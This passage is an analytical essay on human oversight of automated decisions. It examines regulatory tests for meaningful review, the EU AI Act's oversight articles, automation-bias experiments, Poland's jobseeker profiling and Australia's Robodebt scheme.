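None of these rules requires the reviewer to disagree with the machine. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation could still satisfy both the ICO and California if they study each application first. An officer who accepts them all without reading the applications would satisfy neither. The two officers' decisions may look identical, so the ICO's advice to record the reviewer's part in each decision is important.

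The stop-only monitor is harder to classify. A clerk who halts a wrongful refusal can influence what happens, which is one of the ICO's criteria, but can't change the refusal to an award. If a bank used the same screen, the clerk would also fail California's authority condition, because someone else would still have to decide the loan application.

The ICO's own lateness example complicates this. As described, the manager chooses whether to issue a warning, and if the manager declines, the employee doesn't get one. A stop button would give the manager the same choice if pressing it closed the matter. Pressing it would then decide the case, so it would be odd to call the manager's involvement meaningless because the system didn't allow a different penalty.

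A clerk who halts a benefit cut has in effect decided against it if that closes the case. If the system issues the same cut again the following week, the clerk has only delayed it. Neither regulator's test explicitly distinguishes rejecting a decision from delaying it, so an organisation relying on a monitor who can only stop decisions would have to show that a halted decision stays halted.

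## What must oversight have to be effective?

The British and Californian tests determine whether a reviewer's involvement is real, not whether it improves decisions. A loan officer with full authority who studies every case could pass both tests and still spoil more decisions than they correct. The EU AI Act focuses more on results, requiring that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively, but it doesn't define "effectively". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition while the Act was awaiting final approval, and both the EDPS and Chiodo and colleagues have since drawn on it.

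### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** some action open to them would avert the risk.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose that action.
- **Self-control:** they can decide to take the action and carry it out.
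- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

In the benefits office, a clerk with a field for entering a different decision has causal power over every claim. Someone who can only observe lacks that power, as does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores whatever the reviewer enters. An unpleasant option can still be real, so a clerk who would have to stay late to correct a letter still has the power to correct it.

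For epistemic access, the clerk need only know enough to recognise a bad decision and deal with it, but a screen showing just a name and the word "refuse" doesn't provide that. The clerk needs the claimant's records, the eligibility rules, some idea of where the software tends to go wrong, and an understanding of what each button does.

A clerk who is too exhausted to concentrate lacks self-control, but a dull job can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a task so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore recommends giving overseers stimulating work and autonomy. It also suggests that satisfying work may encourage good intentions, although designers can't rule out bad ones. A racist overseeing university admissions could knowingly override the high rankings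 of applicants of colour.

The conditions affect d and a in the earlier formula for the errors that survive a review, e(1 − d·a). Epistemic access largely determines d, the chance that the clerk notices an error. Causal power and fitting intentions affect a, the chance that a noticed error is corrected, which is zero if the clerk has no power to change the decision. Self-control affects both d and a.

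Causal power, however, is always power over a particular risk. A stop button lets a clerk prevent wrongful payments but not wrongful refusals. Even an alert, well-informed and kind clerk can only send a wrongful refusal or delay it. Trivial monitoring therefore fails the causal power condition whenever preventing the harm requires a different decision.

Powerlessness may also weaken the other conditions. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This doesn't show that they actually knew less, but a clerk who feels uninformed is presumably less likely to report a fault.

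Having the power to change decisions isn't enough either. Suppose the office lets the careful clerk from the earlier example keep the override field, but cuts the time for each claim so much that the clerk notices only 10 percent of errors instead of 60 percent. The clerk now corrects 30 wrong decisions and still makes about 49 right ones wrong, so about 319 wrong letters go out, compared with 300 if there were no review.

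In the definition, "sufficient" power and "sufficient" knowledge come close to meaning whatever is enough to reduce the risk, which makes the definition hard to dispute but also hard to apply. Sterz and colleagues consider this vagueness necessary because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different powers, and they don't try to settle how effective oversight must be. Their conditions are probably more useful for finding out why an arrangement fails than for certifying that it works.

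They also identify measures that can backfire. Making reviewers explain their decisions may keep them attentive, but a clerk who has to file a report after every override and never after a confirmation may confirm decisions they know are wrong.

### Authority on paper

In its 2025 briefing, the EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions, not a formality or symbolic gesture. Effective oversight has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", particularly by preventing or reducing harm. Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms.

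The EDPS says that the briefing offers no legal interpretation, so these definitions don't settle what either word means in the GDPR or the AI Act. The briefing's definition of "meaningful" is stricter in one way than the British and Californian tests, because it requires the reviewer to improve the decisions.

In its version of the four conditions, the EDPS also replaces self-control with agency, which includes being able to override a decision when appropriate, and it wants the system itself to provide a way to do so. A stop button that Sterz and colleagues might accept for a factory robot would be harder to accept under this version.

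Giving reviewers authority in a procedure does not ensure that they have it in practice, though organisations often assume it does. The EDPS lists several reasons for this. Reviewers may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right, or feel unqualified to question a system that handles specialised data. The controls may also be too slow or confusing to use in time.

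Its Polish example combines several such obstacles. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to change a jobseeker's category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to use it. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

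An adviser risked becoming a nominal reviewer if the manager discouraged changes, and came close to being a trivial monitor if the manager prohibited changes and enforced the ban. Advisers in both situations used the same system, so an auditor who inspected only the software would have missed the difference.

The EDPS interprets Australia's Robodebt scheme as a failure of intentions. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the automated debt notices, and in theory had the power and understanding to override them. But many processed the notices without a proper review while working under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

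This diagnosis seems a little hard on the employees. Someone who wanted to check every notice but had a quota to meet lacked time, not goodwill. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to epistemic access and, in extreme cases, to causal power. The distinction affects the remedy, since ethics training won't give a willing reviewer time to read the file.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

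Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, is mainly addressed to providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

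The Act lists public authorities' assessments of who is eligible for essential benefits as a high-risk use. Article 14 would therefore normally apply to the benefits office's software if it counts as AI. A simple program that only executes rules written by people may not count, even if the clerk has no power to change its decisions.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is classified as high-risk. Adding a clerk wouldn't take the system out of that category, so the AI Act doesn't create the incentive for token review that exists under Article 22 of the GDPR.

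Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column shows how Sterz and colleagues relate each to their conditions.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | An example for the clerk | Related condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the software often misreads irregular income | Epistemic access |
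| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Recognising that confirming letters has become a habit | Epistemic access and self-control |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Knowing whether "refuse" means ineligible or that a document is missing | Epistemic access |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Entering a different decision | Causal power and self-control |
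| (e) | Intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state | Holding back a cut while existing payments continue | Causal power and self-control |

Sterz and colleagues call the Act's list a loose collection. It ranges from a stop button, which is a specific piece of equipment, to a proper understanding of the system, which could mean almost anything. The list omits the system's inputs, so a clerk might interpret "refuse" correctly without realising that the software had used last year's income. It also has no direct equivalent of fitting intentions, although the Act's penalties give organisations a reason to take oversight seriously.

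*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that Article 26 requires the deployer, here the office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training, and authority" and to support them. Together, Articles 14 and 26 cover both ways of making a clerk powerless. The provider may have breached Article 14 if the screen has no field for a different decision, while Article 26 applies if the field exists but the office forbids the clerk to use it. A ban like the Polish managers' would be hard to reconcile with the duty to give overseers authority.

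The Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer can't act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

If each reviewer independently catches 60 percent of false matches, one reviewer would let 40 in 100 through, but two would let through only 16. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer tends to trust the first, so it matters that they check separately. The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

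The two reviewers can protect people by withholding confirmation, even if neither can say who the person on camera really is. Even the Act's strictest oversight rule therefore relies on a kind of veto.

### Could a stop-only monitor satisfy Article 14?

A provider has some room to argue that a stop button is enough. The measures in Article 14(4) apply only as appropriate and proportionate, and Sterz and colleagues infer that not every high-risk system will have to implement all of them in full. Clause (e) mentions a stop button. Clause (d) joins its options with "or", so a clerk who halts a letter has arguably disregarded the system's output, even though they can't reverse it.

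Chiodo and colleagues read the Act more strictly. They argue that the word "effective" suggests trivial monitoring alone is not enough, because a person with no influence on the outcome can't be effective. This argument is convincing for a clerk whose button does nothing, but less so for someone who can stop a dangerous process, a role that Chiodo and colleagues call crucial for safety.

The structure of Article 14 offers a better argument for the strict reading. Its first two paragraphs set the goal of effective oversight that reduces risk, and the list in paragraph 4 serves that goal. Laux and Ruschemeier likewise treat effectiveness as the standard for legal assessment. On this reading, a stop button that does not reduce the risk to the claimant would be insufficient, even if it met the exact wording of clause (e). Proportionality can also weaken the provider's case, since a decision with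 serious consequences may require a stronger power than stopping the system.

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system and their working environment. Her chapter on Article 14 appeared in a commentary on the Act in May 2026, and Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises both the chapter and a podcast interview with her. Authority is central to her account, so a clerk who can't correct anything fits it poorly. But in the interview she says "human in the loop" can also describe "someone who can press stop", and stresses that each role demands something different. She favours defining the goal of oversight in advance and giving people tasks they can perform well.

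On that approach, whether a stop button is enough depends on what stopping is supposed to achieve. Clause (e) requires the system to halt "in a safe state". A factory robot is usually in a safe state once it stops moving. A benefits claim is too if a clerk halts a cut and existing payments continue. But it would be strange to call a new claim safe while the claimant waits without money.

A monitor who can only stop decisions could therefore plausibly satisfy Article 14 for benefit cuts, if a halted cut stays halted. For new claims, the office would probably also need a caseworker who could decide the halted cases promptly.

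Fink thinks people are not very good at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs but can offer those affected a hearing. A hearing does little good, though, if the person hearing them can't act on what they say.

### Who can reduce automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier say that clause (b) may be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the Act's drafting history to explain why it names this bias and no other. Their main objection is that the Act gives the provider the duty to enable awareness of the bias, although many of its causes are outside the provider's control.

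Research links automation bias to screen design, the information shown, tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty and whether reviewers must answer for their decisions. The software company can change the screen and the instructions, but the office decides whether the clerk has 12 minutes or ten seconds for a claim.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The criticism is stronger for context. Article 14 does mention design, since it requires appropriate "human-machine interface tools", although a design that encourages over-reliance doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias at all. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers still have a duty to enable awareness of the bias, as far as they control its causes, because the Act's articles on oversight should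 be read together. That reading is reasonable, but the Act would be clearer if it stated the duty.

They also worry that providers will assume that notifying people is enough to make them aware. A provider could warn the clerk in the manual that people trust machines too much, yet keep a large green "confirm" button on the screen.

Providers could instead design systems that encourage reviewers to doubt the output too much. Suppose a warning on every claim makes the benefits clerk so suspicious that they change 2 percent of right decisions instead of 0.5 percent. Unless the warning also helped them notice more errors, they would spoil 194 decisions and correct only 180. This would harm the office and its claimants.

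Enforcement would also be difficult. One wrong approval can't prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have lacked information or made an ordinary mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine how the reviewers worked and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

An expert may also need to know what the right decision would have been. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, the provider of a hiring tool promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The tool picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interviews. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which breaks the provider's promise, although picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who accepts the list might be deferring to the machine or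 might reasonably consider the selection fair. EU discrimination law has no fixed ratio to settle the matter, since it has relied more on context than on statistics.

Benefits claims are often easier to assess because the law specifies who qualifies, but people may still disagree about hardship and other matters of judgment.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. This would let the requirements change with the evidence, but it depends on standards that have been slow to arrive.

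### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. The Act's high-risk duties were generally due to start on 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Unlike the proposed changes to the GDPR, this delay is law. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

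The lawmakers said the delay was needed because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to be established. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the extra time should let companies have these materials before the duties begin. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. But Sterz and colleagues point out that courts may still have to decide whether the oversight is effective, so a poor standard might not survive a legal challenge.

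The Commission's guidance has also been late. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission missed a February 2026 deadline and released drafts for consultation on 19 May. These drafts help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leaves the requirements to separate guidelines, which under the amended Act must cover Articles 14 and 26. The Commission could use those separate guidelines to explain when a stop button is enough, but its guidelines don't bind courts, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

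The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). If a system is already on the market when the relevant duties start, however, they apply only once its design changes significantly. Providers can also keep selling new units of an unchanged model. A bank could therefore use an old credit-scoring system indefinitely without having to meet Article 14, and its provider would have a reason not to change the design.

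Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. If the benefits office installs its software before December 2027 and the provider doesn't redesign it, the office could have another 32 months before the oversight duties apply. At 10,000 decisions a year, the system would make about 800 more errors in that time. The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions would still apply to those cases.

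## Do reviewers who have the power to override use it well?

The AI Act and the British and Californian tests all rely on giving reviewers authority. Suppose the benefits office complies by adding a field for entering a different decision and telling the clerk to use it. The clerk can still confirm wrong decisions or change correct ones, and reviewers in experiments have done both. In systems in actual use, reviewers have sometimes barely used their power to override, and not always because they trusted the machine.

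### Missed errors and new ones

Few reviewers are better qualified than radiologists to disagree with a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch of the University of Cologne, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. They graded each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast scans. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Some of the suggestions for the other 40 were wrong.

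The radiologists could reject any suggestion, but many accepted the wrong ones. According to the trade publication Inside Precision Medicine, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct grade almost 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, and less than 20 percent when it was wrong. Among those with more than 15 years' experience on average, the figure fell from 82 to 45.5 percent. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that moderately experienced radiologists were right in 24.8 percent of the cases with wrong suggestions.

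Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected. They gave the wrong grade in 18 percent of cases where the suggestion was right. At those rates, they would correct more grades than they spoiled only if the system was wrong in more than about 28 percent of cases. For the inexperienced group, the threshold is above 50 percent.

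This isn't a good argument for removing radiologists. The researchers planted the errors, and people may behave differently when errors are rarer or when a patient is waiting for the result. A wrong grade may also be only one step from the right one and have little effect on treatment. Because every reading came with a suggestion, the figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done without one.

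A second experiment varied whether people had the power to override. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people online to make predictions using a recommendation from either an algorithm or another participant. Some had to delegate the prediction completely, while others could adjust the recommendation. The first group's position resembled trivial monitoring, since they could not change the prediction once they had chosen its source.

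Sele and Chugunova found that participants chose an algorithm over an equally accurate human 66 percent of the time. Letting participants adjust the algorithm's recommendation raised their preference for it by 7 percentage points but made the resulting decisions less accurate. Participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, which is when an adjustment would have helped most.

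Letting people correct a system could therefore make it more popular but lead to worse decisions. Sele and Chugunova expect this trade-off to depend on how reliable the system is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether the reviewer can see and understand the information behind a recommendation. A caseworker who can telephone a claimant has advantages over a participant in an online prediction task.

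### Rejecting advice without removing its bias

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran it in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

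First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They did as many sums as they could in five minutes, which represented job performance. They also received some money, which was tripled, and chose how much of it to give back, which represented repaying a loan.

The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict the results. The "generic" models used each applicant's gender and nationality, as well as their age, education, income and interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

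Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those with advice which kind of model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had chosen, so they had a reason to follow good advice.

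The professionals mostly didn't follow the AI advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

The advice had only a small effect on each choice, but it still affected who was successful overall. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men with similar characteristics. This preference disappeared when professionals had advice from a fair model. When the advice came from a generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

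Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That fits how often the professionals rejected advice. But a good overseer would have been selective, rejecting a generic model's advice when gender or nationality had been decisive and otherwise taking it seriously. These professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones, despite the warning, so their frequent rejections didn't filter out the bias.

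People's own preferences also influenced their choices, about as much with a model as without one. So the fair models didn't stop people from acting on their preferences, but they also didn't help people discriminate more precisely, as some researchers had feared they would.

It isn't obvious what a good override would have been in this experiment. The generic banking model was right about 92 percent of the time and the fair one about 85 percent, so a banker who overruled the generic model to avoid discriminating might have lost money. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers did not test either model on separate data. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

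### One profile in 170

The Polish tool for sorting jobseekers into categories let job-centre counsellors change the result, but they rarely did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed only 0.58 percent of profiles. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had used the option at least once, which means many knew it worked.

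In 2014, counsellors were responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people each, so a rate of 0.58 percent meant that a counsellor changed the category of one or two of them.

About a third of unemployed people ended up in the lowest category, which excluded them from most of the job centres' programmes. Staff made few changes even though many job centres were dissatisfied with the tool. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in a government evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed.

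Counsellors had practical reasons to leave a profile unchanged. To change one, they were expected to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

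In one understaffed office, counsellors saw 60 to 70 people a day, for about seven minutes each. Across the country, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and in 2015, 69 percent took no more than four minutes. During each interview, the counsellor had to answer 16 on-screen questions about the person, which left little time to ask whether the resulting category made sense.

### Influence that leaves no override

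Counting changed profiles also misses much of what the counsellors did. The tool used 24 answers, only eight of which came automatically from existing records. Counsellors supplied the other 16 by asking open questions and matching each reply to a fixed list that the jobseeker could not see.

The listed answers often didn't fit the person's situation. One question was about what made it hard for the person to take up work, and none of its 22 possible answers covered homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, one counsellor might tick "too much competition", while another might look for a listed health problem. A third approach was to make sure the person ended up in the lowest category, regardless of the automatic score.

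Four years later, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska examined why counsellors who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to override it (*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, 2022). This was partly because the counsellors worked around it without openly correcting it.

Many of the counsellors' answers were real queries in Chiodo and colleagues' terms, because a different answer could lead to a different category. Interpreting a homeless person's reply is more like deciding whether a bank deposit was a gift than like typing in an income. So the Polish system was not trivial monitoring, at least where counsellors were free to interpret the replies, even though more than 99 percent of its results went unchanged.

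This hidden influence did not necessarily help jobseekers. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), staff sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the person's expectations. But a counsellor who steered a homeless person into the lowest category left them with almost no support, and the person could neither see which answers the counsellor had ticked nor appeal against the category. When staff override a decision openly, they at least leave a written reason that someone else can examine.

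A low override rate would be hard to interpret even without these workarounds. The rate could be 0.58 percent because the profiles were nearly always right, because counsellors didn't check them, or because counsellors checked, disagreed and decided that a justification wasn't worth the trouble. The dissatisfaction with the tool makes the first explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since staff can find a correct category useless.

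Knowing how many profiles were wrong would help to separate these explanations. But an auditor can't look up "employment potential" the way they might look up a claimant's income, so the difficulty that Laux and Ruschemeier describe in hiring arises here too.

A high override rate does not prove that reviewers use the power well. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often went against the advice, but earned no more than colleagues who had none.

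### How much review did Robodebt have?

The EDPS's account would make Robodebt a large-scale example of nominal review. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme describes it rather differently in its overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length.

Before Robodebt, the Australian welfare department compared tax and benefit records mainly to choose cases for investigation. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, concentrating on those with the largest discrepancies. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the difference, required employers to provide detailed payment information. These officers had authority, independent information and enough time to use both. They could find out things the data match didn't contain, though that doesn't prove they always got the answer right.

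Under Robodebt, the employer's figure became the main evidence, and recipients had to disprove it. If they didn't respond, the system spread their earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging would assign them $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 when they earned nothing. The system could then treat benefits they had been entitled to as a debt.

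The department wanted to reduce, and preferably eliminate, human involvement at its end. It left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online, and it told officers to direct callers to the online system. After September 2016, it sent out 20,000 notices a week, whereas officers had previously reviewed that many files in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

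So Robodebt, in its main form, seems to have had much less human review than the EDPS's account implies. The officers who remained may not have had the power to correct errors either. In January 2017, a long-serving employee told a journalist about the scheme's problems. According to a summary of the complaint quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the employee alleged that officers were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided.

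If that is right, these officers were closer to trivial monitors than to nominal reviewers. The government dismissed the employee's claims as incorrect in a media statement. But the department introduced a manual check, and the Royal Commission took this as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid. The amount of review therefore changed during the scheme, which may be one reason accounts of it differ.

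Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that discomfort with uncertainty was one of many reasons so many people trusted the system despite constant criticism. This may help explain how some officials behaved. But if the department had forbidden an officer to check a result, we don't need psychology to explain why the officer let it through.

It also isn't clear that more people would have solved the problem with Robodebt, because the error was in the rule, and it made little difference whether a person or a computer applied it. In 2015 the department ran a manual version, in which staff carried out the process but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* nevertheless summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop".

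In pilots that year, only about 40 percent of recipients had made contact. The Royal Commission concluded that if the response rate was the same under the full scheme, 60 percent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations on automation that are more specific than the lawyer's summary. It recommended a clear way to seek review, plain explanations of how a system works, and access to its rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and better ways for frontline staff to give feedback. Staff feedback might have helped recipients more than another signature on each notice, because staff had warned that data matching would produce incorrect debts.

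An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) argues that nothing has changed since the recommendations on automation. It describes newer government decisions where a reviewer, even at the Administrative Review Tribunal, can only order another assessment, and then the system decides again. If so, the reviewer is a stop-only monitor, although a new assessment could give the system better information.

### Why confirming is easier than correcting

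Polish counsellors had to explain themselves when they disagreed with the tool, but not when they agreed. Suppose the clerk in the benefits office had to write a report that takes 30 minutes after every override, and nothing after a confirmation. With 12 minutes for each claim, every override would put the clerk two and a half claims behind. If the office also expected 40 decisions a day, the clerk would have to work late or hurry through other people's claims to make up the time.

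Fear of blame can have a stronger effect than workload. Suppose the clerk thinks a refusal is 60 percent likely to be wrong. If a wrong refusal and a wrong award are equally bad, the clerk should override it. But if the office blames the clerk for mistaken overrides and the software for mistaken confirmations, overriding carries a 40 percent risk of blame and confirming carries none. Confirming would be safer for the clerk even if they were 95 percent sure the refusal was wrong. If the office blamed clerks equally for both mistakes, the risk would be 40 percent for overriding and 60 percent for confirming, and the clerk's interests would match the claimant's.

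One reason to make reviewers explain their decisions is that the hiring and lending experiment found that people's own preferences affected their choices. Without a written reason, it is hard to tell a justified correction from a prejudiced one. The problem is requiring reasons only for overrides, because a confirmation can be just as careless or prejudiced.

Targets can have a similar effect without any rule about overrides. According to the extracts published by Self Employed Australia, the Royal Commission found that decision-makers in the department measured Robodebt's success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. By that measure, an officer who took an afternoon to establish that someone owed no debt had completed only one review and saved no money. British hiring managers who only glance at low-scoring candidates may face a milder version of this pressure when they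 have many applications to review.

The power to override is also less useful if the reviewer has no information beyond what the system uses. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals and the generic models worked from the same six characteristics, so the professionals could add only their opinion of how much each should count. In the interviews, participants thought their real contribution was assessing an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities, which the experiment gave them little opportunity to do.

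The radiologists had an advantage because they could examine the image itself. The large gap between the most and least experienced groups suggests that direct access to the evidence helps people who know how to interpret it. A clerk who sees only the system's summary of a claim has neither that access nor that skill, however much authority the office gives them.

Reviewers also need feedback on their decisions. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they had none on their own performance or the AI's. If the office never tells the clerk which overrides were right, the clerk can't learn which doubts are worth acting on. After a few overrides that seem to have no effect, the clerk might understandably stop making them.

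### Where experiments and offices differ

Professionals in the hiring and lending experiment went against the model's advice nearly half the time, even when it clearly favoured one applicant, while Polish counsellors changed one profile in 170. The effort and scrutiny involved in disagreeing probably explain part of this gap. In the experiment, disagreeing took no more effort than agreeing, and nobody had to answer to a supervisor for it. In Poland, counsellors had to justify a change in writing, in a system that the ministry could monitor.

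The comparison is loose, though, because the counsellors had supplied most of the answers behind each profile and so could influence the result without overriding it. They were also doing a different job with a different tool. To isolate the effect of justification, an experiment would have to give similar reviewers the same cases and require only some of them to explain their overrides.

The experimental results are more consistent on whether people override the right cases, and they suggest that people often don't. The most experienced radiologists failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions, participants in the prediction task intervened less on the worst recommendations, and the hiring and banking professionals treated biased and fair advice alike. The Polish figures are compatible with this but can't confirm it, because they only show how many profiles counsellors changed,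 without showing how many needed changing.

Experiments and evidence from offices make up for some of each other's weaknesses. In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which suggestions are wrong, but participants don't spend months with the same system, and their mistakes have little consequence for them. The hiring and banking professionals, for example, earned about six and four euros on average. Evidence from offices shows the effects of quotas, managers and habit, but usually lacks a reliable record of the right answers. It also misses cases that a reviewer influenced earlier in the process and bad rules that an organisation dropped because it expected staff to object.

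All three experiments are also old by the standards of AI. The Joint Research Centre's models were simple statistical classifiers trained on 528 people, and the mammography study used suggestions the researchers had chosen. Kaya and Bogers (2026) report that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and combined hiring decisions are still scarce. Current language models can write a fluent justification for every recommendation. This might help a reviewer find the flaw in a bad decision, or it might make the decision more persuasive, and we can't tell from experiments with much simpler advice which effect is larger.

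## Who is blamed, and who benefits, when the reviewer had no control?

An organisation can blame a reviewer for a bad decision whether or not the reviewer could have changed it. If a claimant loses their home because of a wrongful refusal, the benefits office's records will show that a clerk pressed "confirm", but they may not show that the clerk could not enter anything else.

### The moral crumple zone

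The anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation. Elish stresses that this can happen by accident as well as by design.

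One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors. The autopilot couldn't work without those readings, so it disconnected and left the pilots to fly the plane, and the flight computer turned off its usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it.

The cockpit's design made the mistake harder to correct. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane's angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

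French investigators found a combination of causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback the system gave them, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones. Elish also criticises the rules for certifying autopilots, which count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, the pilot is therefore the only part of the system left to blame.

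The pilots were flying the plane and could have recovered from the stall, so they were not trivial monitors. Elish argues that automation had left them badly prepared to recover. Someone who can't change the outcome at all is a more extreme case, and might seem even more likely to take the blame.

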